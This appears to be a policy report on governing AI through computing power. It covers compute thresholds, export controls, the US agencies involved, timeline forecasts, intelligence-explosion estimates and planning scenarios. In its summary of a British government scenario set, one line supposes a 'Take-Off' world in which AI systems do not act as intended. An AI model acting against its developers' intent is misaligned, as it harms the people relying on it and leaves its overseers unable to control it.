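# Setting government policy on AI computing power when timelines are uncertain

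## What compute governance is and who decides it

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to influence how AI develops. "Compute" means both the computing power that trains or runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. Advanced AI systems need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that can see, count or withhold those chips gains some influence over who builds such systems and how fast. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, the European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with a great deal of compute, and many governments help pay for chip factories and supercomputers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of why such measures belong together and what else they could do. It credits 2018 work by Tim Hwang as among the first to recognise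 that hardware could be used this way.

Each of these policies requires somebody to choose a number or a list, and a good choice depends on how soon AI becomes much more capable, which nobody knows. A rule designed for twenty years of slow progress may come too late if the decisive systems are two years away. But if those systems take longer to arrive, a rule written for a two-year timeline may do long and needless damage to trade and research. Officials therefore need numbers and lists that can be changed, and they need to know who has the power to change them.

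### The units

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 40 million years to do that many.

FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Domestic AI laws tend to set limits on the amount, and export rules on the speed. US export rules express a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit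 numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Chips typically run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so TPP stays roughly the same whichever number format the manufacturer quotes.

Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that is small by present standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day during training. About 120 American homes use the same amount. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, while a large training run needs tens of thousands. But a popular model runs in many copies at once, and inference takes most of the world's AI compute. In 2021, Amazon's cloud division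 estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload.

### Why hardware is a point of control

Governing compute makes sense only if compute affects what AI can do, and there is strong evidence that it does. Researchers have found "scaling laws", mathematical relationships in which a model's prediction errors fall as its size, data and training compute grow, and developers have acted on them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or slightly more. Companies made up the difference by buying more chips.

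The paper then names four properties that make compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs. One is that large installations are detectable. Even without cooling, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, as much as some 20,000 American homes. Another is that chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can refuse or disconnect a user. Nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has been published, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but they have no comparable way to count talent.

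Finally, few companies supply AI computing power, so a rule that binds them reaches most of the market. At the time of the 2024 paper, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC held roughly 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres.

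Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think those rules alone would miss the worst risks because a model is hard to contain once it is finished. Thieves can steal its weights, anyone can copy weights that a developer has published, and running a single copy takes too little hardware for anyone to notice. The researchers also concede that a small specialised model, such as one for military use, can be dangerous without much compute, and that an inspector can learn little about the work inside a data centre from its location.

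### What has weakened since 2024

Training compute has become a less reliable measure of capability as algorithms have improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer can reach the same capability with a sixteenth of the compute. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore misses models as capable as those it once covered. This may be the hardest of the changes since 2024 to address, because new rules can improve reporting or close loopholes but cannot stop better methods from spreading.

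Detection has become less certain too. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but that figure comes from cooperative settings. Accuracy drops when a developer spreads one training run across several cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their work.

A company that cannot import chips can still rent them in another country's data centre. The US export-control agency gave this as the reason for its November 2026 rule on remote access. Chips can still be counted, but the EU, the UK and the United States under its 2023 rules all relied on companies' own figures for how much computation they had done, and Ansari found that none of the three had built an independent way to check those figures.

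The supply chain is still considerably concentrated, though Ansari argues that this will not last. The 2024 paper had already noted that Chinese manufacturers could make a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones. Ansari cites estimates that any control built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as the concentration may last, so even a government that expects AI to progress slowly has a reason to begin the engineering early.

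### The levers

Tightening a lever means bringing more activity under control or setting harder conditions, and loosening it means the reverse. Training-compute thresholds can be confusing because lowering the number tightens them.

| Lever | How it works | To tighten | To loosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-compute threshold | Duties such as reporting or safety testing apply once a model's training passes a set number of FLOP | Lower the number or add duties | Raise the number or drop duties |
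| Export controls | Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or companies | Cover slower chips or more buyers, or refuse more licences | Exempt chips or buyers, or grant more licences |
| Chip tracking and customer checks | Owners report where chips are, and cloud companies verify who rents them | Demand more reports and check them | Exempt more owners, or make reporting voluntary |
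| Caps and halts | The government limits the compute that one training run may use, or orders runs to stop | Lower the cap or order a stop | Raise the cap or let runs resume |
| Public spending on compute | The government pays for chip factories, supercomputers or researchers' access to them | Attach security or reporting conditions, or spend less | Spend more, with fewer conditions |

Caps and halts are still mostly proposals. Ansari describes one plan for a "Global Compute Pause Button", with limits built into the chips, and judges that international schemes of this sort have not gone beyond concepts or early negotiation. Public spending differs from the other measures because its main purpose is to add compute. Sastry and colleagues put the American and European chip subsidy laws at about $50 billion each, but not all of that money reaches AI. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters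 of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) covers up to $389 million under the American law, all for energy semiconductors.

### Who holds the levers in the United States

Since President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026, official US documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. An "SI chip" in a federal rule is therefore an AI chip. Legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

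The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has the most developed of the American powers over compute. It controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When BIS (2023) revised its chip controls, it said the aim was to keep China from getting technology that would modernise its military. These powers cover exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, but not an American company training a model in the United States on its own chips.

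BIS can move this lever in several ways, some of them very quick:

- It can change how it judges applications. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which loosened the control without removing the licence requirement.
- It can issue guidance. In May 2026 BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need licences for chips going to companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries, even where the chips themselves go elsewhere.
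- It can stop enforcing a rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration had issued that January. Only in November 2026 did BIS formally repeal most of it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the uncertainty in between about which parts still counted.
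- It can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after BIS announced it, with 60 days for comments to follow.

BIS does not always make the decision itself. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council, which is the president's security staff, and the Treasury had directed and written the November rule. Anyone trying to predict whether chip controls will tighten has to watch the White House as well as BIS.

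The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models but has no power to control compute. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A presidential order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In June, the center had no statute of its own, and a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

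The center's independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). The version published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This matters for compute policy because the center is an obvious place for the government to learn what new models can do.

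Congress could put any of the five levers into law, and it controls the money. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, because repealing it takes a vote in Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the first American compute threshold, with reporting duties for developers and for owners of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has been slow to legislate, although the House did pass the Remote Access Security Act, on renting chips from abroad, by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) forecasts more congressional oversight in the coming year, after big Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterms. Hearings and document requests can put pressure on the agencies well before any bill passes.

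States can regulate developers that do business within their borders, and they have a say over where data centres go. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, and the state enacted a narrower law in 2025. After some Republicans in Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, an executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and others to act against those laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so much will depend on the courts. The order would leave AI compute and data-centre infrastructure to the states, with limited exceptions, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2025).

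### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU set its threshold by statute, in the AI Act of 2024. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the Act. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The law has no formula for updating it automatically, as Ansari points out, so someone has to decide when the number is out of date. The AI Office has no role in export licences, which national governments issue. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines.

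Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, who have no statutory duty to allow it. This arrangement has no compute threshold that could become outdated, but it lasts only as long as the companies cooperate. The government also funds public computing for researchers through its AI Research Resource.

China is the main target of American chip controls and has policy tools of its own. Sastry and colleagues note that its government responded to the controls by restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers need, and it has long invested in supercomputers and a domestic chip industry. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that Chinese policy circles have also discussed a compute threshold. American policy affects how hard China pushes for its own chip supply, but analysts disagree about how much. Some think the 2022 controls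 sped up China's drive for independent chipmaking, while others reply that the drive was under way long before.

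## Choosing the AI timeline scenarios to plan for

Experts may disagree about when very capable AI will arrive right up until it does, so an agency that waits for them to agree may wait too long. It can instead pick a few scenarios, write down what each one assumes, and check its rules against all of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. They compare it to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is.

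Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The exact definition affects policy. In war games held in 2024, participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Where the forecasts stand

Sarma and colleagues group forecasting methods into families. Surveys collect predicted dates from AI researchers. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's predictions and score them for accuracy. Compute-based models estimate how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers will have it. Trend extrapolation projects measurements forward, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete. The review also treats company spending on AI infrastructure, which exceeds $300 billion a year, as an indirect forecast.

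Some of the earliest dates come from people who build AI or invest in it. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, leaders at top AI companies were among those who expected AGI within one to four years. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI in 2027 in his *State of AI Report 2026*. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, that the report doesn't define AGI.

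The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, explains its early dates in more detail. It forecasts a narrower event than AGI, the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI. A median, here and in the table, is the date by which forecasters think an event is as likely as not to have happened. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. By August, the group's dates were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave later dates in a spring 2026 survey, which Lee also reports.

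| Event | Forecast | Forecaster | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder | 60% likely by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI, by the platform's own criteria | Median of about 2033 | Metaculus users, early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | Median of 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
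| AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human | Median of 2050 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | Lee |
| Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 | AI researchers, 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |

The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the same survey, and many readers would consider the two events nearly the same, so wording accounts for a good part of the spread, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, using the same data and the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

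The forecasts have all moved earlier, though. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The Metaculus median, which was about 2070 in 2020, has also moved earlier. A well-known compute-based model from 2020 gave a date of about 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030.

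### How far to trust them

Sarma and colleagues rate three signals as highly robust: the growth of compute, the growth of investment, and forecasts' shift toward earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and any specific date and forecasts of economic impact as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a year. Officials can reasonably rely on the direction of the forecasts while treating each date as a guess.

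AGI hasn't happened, so forecasters have no track record on it, but they do have one on recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress. These results are only a moderate reason to take early AGI dates seriously, since skill at predicting the next year may not carry over to an unprecedented event in 2035.

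The dates from the AI Futures Project also depend on a few inputs that nobody can measure well. Lifland and colleagues prefer a method based on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives mid-2028. If uplift today is only 1.2, the date moves to mid-2029. If uplift is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030.

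Two other methods, which extrapolate task length and company revenue, give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat encouraging, though the same three people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have favored their existing views. They also compared *AI 2027* with actual events and found that progress has been roughly 70–90% as fast as the scenario described.

Since August, the group's forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. So an agency can use them as a baseline for policy, but not as predictions of what will happen if it acts.

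### The disputes behind the spread

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the real disagreement to three questions. One is whether scaling up today's methods with more compute and data is enough to reach AGI. People who think it is point out that scaling laws have held across several orders of magnitude and that larger models have proved good at a wide range of tasks. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan properly. A stronger version of the sceptics' argument is that current systems couldn't even invent the methods that would replace them.

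Training data is a more concrete worry. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. The slowdown sceptics predict hasn't happened so far. Todd reports that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation time when answering, and better software around the models have kept producing gains. Sarma and colleagues expect the best test to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training.

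People also disagree about how quickly capable AI would change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after adopting electricity. Regulation, liability and the work of reorganising companies could cause a similar delay with AI. Optimists answer that a sufficiently capable system could help solve its own deployment problems, which no earlier technology could do. Current evidence can't settle this, because slow early results are consistent with AI either disappointing or taking off later.

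For most compute policy, this second dispute matters less than the other two, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not the economy has changed. For the same reason, it makes sense to build scenarios around what AI developers can do rather than around productivity or employment.

The remaining question is whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress, and by how much. It matters most for compute policy because the answer affects how much time governments have and whether chips still limit what developers can do.

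### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in detail. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an "intelligence explosion" as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software improvements because a developer can use a better model for research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

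The process is a loop in which AI systems that can do research help produce better or cheaper AI systems, which add to the research workforce. The starting workforce could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one set of tests models used around 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, a day's tokens are equivalent to 20 million researcher-days of work. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones.

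Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

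Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it was at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

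These estimates are weak. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues discuss several other things that could stop the loop:

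- **Compute for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test ideas. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. If small experiments predict large-scale results well enough, it may.
- **Data.** AI can check its own work in mathematics and programming and learn from the results. In biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory work.
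- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold back everything else, but nobody has good data on which jobs those are.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Lifland and colleagues added retraining time to their own model in August and got a somewhat slower acceleration.

The evidence makes an explosion plausible but not the obvious outcome. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains haven't yet reached the level that would start one, though they think newer systems are getting close. The item about experiments is the most important on the list for a compute regulator, and the paper calls the evidence on it mixed.

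### Three scenarios

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to decide in advance which dimensions matter and then choose scenarios that differ as much as possible along them, rather than plan for the few most likely futures. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Without dimensions chosen in advance, current worries dominate the selection, as in the United States, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios for emergencies involved terrorism.

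For compute policy, the scenarios differ mainly in the date when AI does most AI research, meaning more than half of the research and engineering at a leading developer, with people supervising only at a high level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines once AI reaches the same 50% mark. Three scenarios cover the range of dates.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
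| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does most AI research | By about 2028 | During the 2030s | After 2040, or so gradually that no single year stands out |
| Today's methods | Are enough, with small improvements | Keep improving but need some new ideas | Reach limits that only a new approach can overcome, or improve slowly |
| Economic effects before then | Small, because much of the progress happens inside AI companies | Visible in national statistics | Spread over decades |
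| Time to prepare, from December 2026 | About 2 years | 3 to 13 years | More than 13 years |

If the event comes in 2029, it belongs with the short scenario, since an extra year would allow few additional measures to mature.

The short scenario is a realistic possibility. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, but this is one company's measure of its own work. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete and find that by mid-2028 it could complete research projects lasting several months, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

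The survey medians of 2047 and 2050 are for AGI, not for the automation of AI research, so they give the long scenario little support. AI research is digital work with many clear measures of success, and Chan and colleagues expect that AI may well automate it before most other jobs. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 could consistently expect AI to do most AI research in the 2030s. The view that current methods will hit a fundamental limit supports the long scenario better. The scenario also has to cover a prolonged stagnation like those AI research has been through before, which Sarma and colleagues consider plausible but don't develop.

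### Speed after automation, and China's distance

Two more variables can change what each scenario means for policy. One is how fast AI improves once it does most of the research. "Fast" can mean that progress reaches ten times today's pace within two years, roughly as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. "Slow" can mean that progress stays within two or three times today's pace because compute, data or time limit it. Some experts cited by Sarma and colleagues expect a decade or more between full automation of research and AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

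The other variable is the gap between American and Chinese developers, which Lifland and colleagues put at about seven months on a composite of many benchmarks. A forum copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives about four months and adds that the measure arguably understates the gap. A planner could treat any gap under a year as narrow.

If AI progress became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would be equivalent to almost six years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that this could let a state turn a modest lead into a decisive military one, and that rivals who saw it coming might threaten or attack first. The size of the lead also roughly limits how long the United States could pause on its own before Chinese developers caught up, if they continued at their present speed.

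An agency can write its plan for the three dates, then check whether fast progress or a narrow gap would make any of the rules fail. It doesn't need a separate plan for each of the 12 combinations of date, speed and distance.

### The British scenarios

The UK government already has a set of its own. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the government's science office, describes five possible worlds in 2030. It groups them by how fast AI has advanced:

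- Progress has slowed, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn" the harms are mostly contained. In "Open Frontier" adoption is wider and security measures struggle.
- Progress has continued, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Workers adapt in "Augmented Growth", while "Transformation Economy" has widespread job losses and most of the profits go abroad.
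- Progress has taken off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Take-Off" combines this with a race between developers and with AI systems that don't act as intended.

The GO-Science scenarios describe different levels of AI capability in the same year, whereas the short, medium and long scenarios give different years for reaching the same capability. "Take-Off" is closest to a short timeline with fast progress afterwards. The two GO-Science scenarios with continued progress lead most naturally to the medium scenario, and the two with slower progress to the long one. Neither set assigns probabilities. The GO-Science scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can test policies against them.

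Dates are more useful for chip policy, because an official needs to know whether a measure that takes six years will be ready in time. A set of scenarios that stops at 2030 is too short for that. But dates alone don't show how disruptive AI will be, and long timelines don't guarantee an easy job for regulators. In the British set's "Open Frontier" scenario, AI causes a good deal of disruption even though progress has slowed. In a first-pass assessment, Mengesha and colleagues compared their own library of AI crises with the five worlds and found that each crisis fitted at least two of them, although most were closer to "Take-Off" than to "Slow Burn".

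### How long compute stays a bottleneck

Compute can limit both who builds the most capable model first and who can match that model later. Better algorithms weaken the second limit much sooner, because they keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, while the leading developers use the compute they save to build even more capable models.

In the short scenario, chips remain scarce and their supply concentrated until AI does most of the research. It is unsettled whether experiments will then need ever more compute. If they do, chips will continue to limit how fast AI improves. If they don't, nine doublings of training efficiency in 17 months would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 500-fold. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start would take about 2 × 10²³ at the end, far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Chips would still matter, because they would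 determine how many AI researchers a company or country could run.

Two years is very little time for new measures. Controls built into chips would take five and a half to eight years by the estimates Ansari cites, too long for this scenario. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they review could also come too late, and they recommend starting now with whatever can be done quickly.

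For much of the medium scenario, access to compute probably still determines who develops new capabilities first, but limited access no longer keeps others from reproducing older ones. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it falls about 1,600-fold by the start of 2035. The concentration of the chip industry may also fade between 2032 and 2034, if it lasts about as long as Ansari expects. Controls built into chips could be widespread by the same years if engineers started now. They would be ready in time if automation came in 2036, but not if it came in 2031. Starting in 2030 would delay them until between 2035 and 2038 and use up most of the decade.

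The long scenario leaves time for almost any slow measure, including new laws, treaties and hardware. It is also the scenario in which compute is least likely to remain a bottleneck. More countries will probably make advanced chips by then, and algorithms will have had many more years to improve. If progress requires an entirely new approach to AI, that approach may not need today's kind of chip or such large training runs, and a rule written in FLOP might no longer cover the systems it was meant to regulate.

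## Setting a training-compute threshold for domestic rules

The main advantage of a training-compute threshold is that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, whereas nobody can test what a model does until it exists. The main weakness, as described earlier, is that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide what duties it triggers, what the number is, how developers count compute toward it, which companies it should cover and who can change it.

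### What duties the threshold triggers

How much harm a wrong threshold does depends on the duty it triggers. If developers above the threshold only have to notify a regulator, setting it too low does little harm, because the worst result is some paperwork about harmless models. If they have to pay for an audit every year, the same threshold could hurt a small firm. Keeping a model off the market is too drastic a step to base on a FLOP count alone.

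President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, imposed light duties on developers, who had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological data, in an attempt to cover small specialised systems that the general threshold would miss.

The EU AI Act requires more of developers. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the Act presumes that a model above its 10²⁵ threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

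California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Developers can easily meet these requirements on paper. For example, xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety framework written in general terms (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). California officials have no realistic way to demand more.

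New York and Illinois followed California. IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts that New York's RAISE Act at first differed a good deal from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on those of California and New York. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the three laws share their scope and definitions, and Illinois adds audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend.

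In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The table also includes a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that leaked in October.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Main duties |
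| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | Same scope as California | Similar to California, with a state oversight office |
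| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted mid-2026 | Same scope as California | Similar to California, plus independent audits |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Published framework, audits by licensed auditors, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee | 10²⁶ FLOP, with higher tiers based on AI spending | Published framework, report on each new model, annual independent audits |
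| Anthropic draft bill | Circulating in Congress | 10²⁵ FLOP; Anthropic's underlying framework adds a test of company size | Independent evaluation, reports of imminent risk, possible court orders to block a model |

### Which number

Each chip in the cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s mentioned earlier can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. It reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks and California's 10²⁶ in a little under five months. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the shorter run costs about $21 million and the longer one about $210 million. A well-funded start-up could pay for the shorter run, but few could pay for the longer one.

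Neither threshold corresponds to the same level of capability for long, because algorithms become more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP now will take C/gᵗ after t years. At three times a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶/3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A model with that capability could then be trained with far less compute than California's threshold and only slightly more than the EU's.

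Published estimates of the yearly factor run from under 3 to about 60. Much of the difference comes from what researchers measure. Lower estimates tend to be based on how much compute a model needs to predict text equally well. The highest come from comparing later models with earlier ones on tests of ability, so they also include gains from better training data and from training on a stronger model's outputs. The broader measure is more relevant to a regulator, because a model that has caught up by copying is just as capable. But a model cannot get ahead of another by copying it, so projecting a factor of 60 over several years is risky.

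The table applies four rates. The last two columns start from 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the compute behind today's leading models.

| Efficiency gain per year | A 10²⁶ capability two years later | Time for a 10²⁷ capability to fall to 10²⁶ | Time for it to fall to 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (halving every nine months) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30 months | 60 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months | 50 months |
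| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 7 months | 13 months |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, developers could match today's best models without reaching California's threshold by early 2029. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, they could do so by the middle of 2027, which would be too soon for most legislatures to respond, even in the medium scenario.

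So efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but growing budgets are a reason to raise it. Sastry and colleagues reported a six-month doubling, or a factor of four a year. At that pace, a company whose largest run today uses 10²⁵ FLOP will pass 10²⁶ in 20 months. A threshold that only the leading companies crossed when lawmakers set it will soon cover the companies behind them, and later firms that nobody would call frontier developers.

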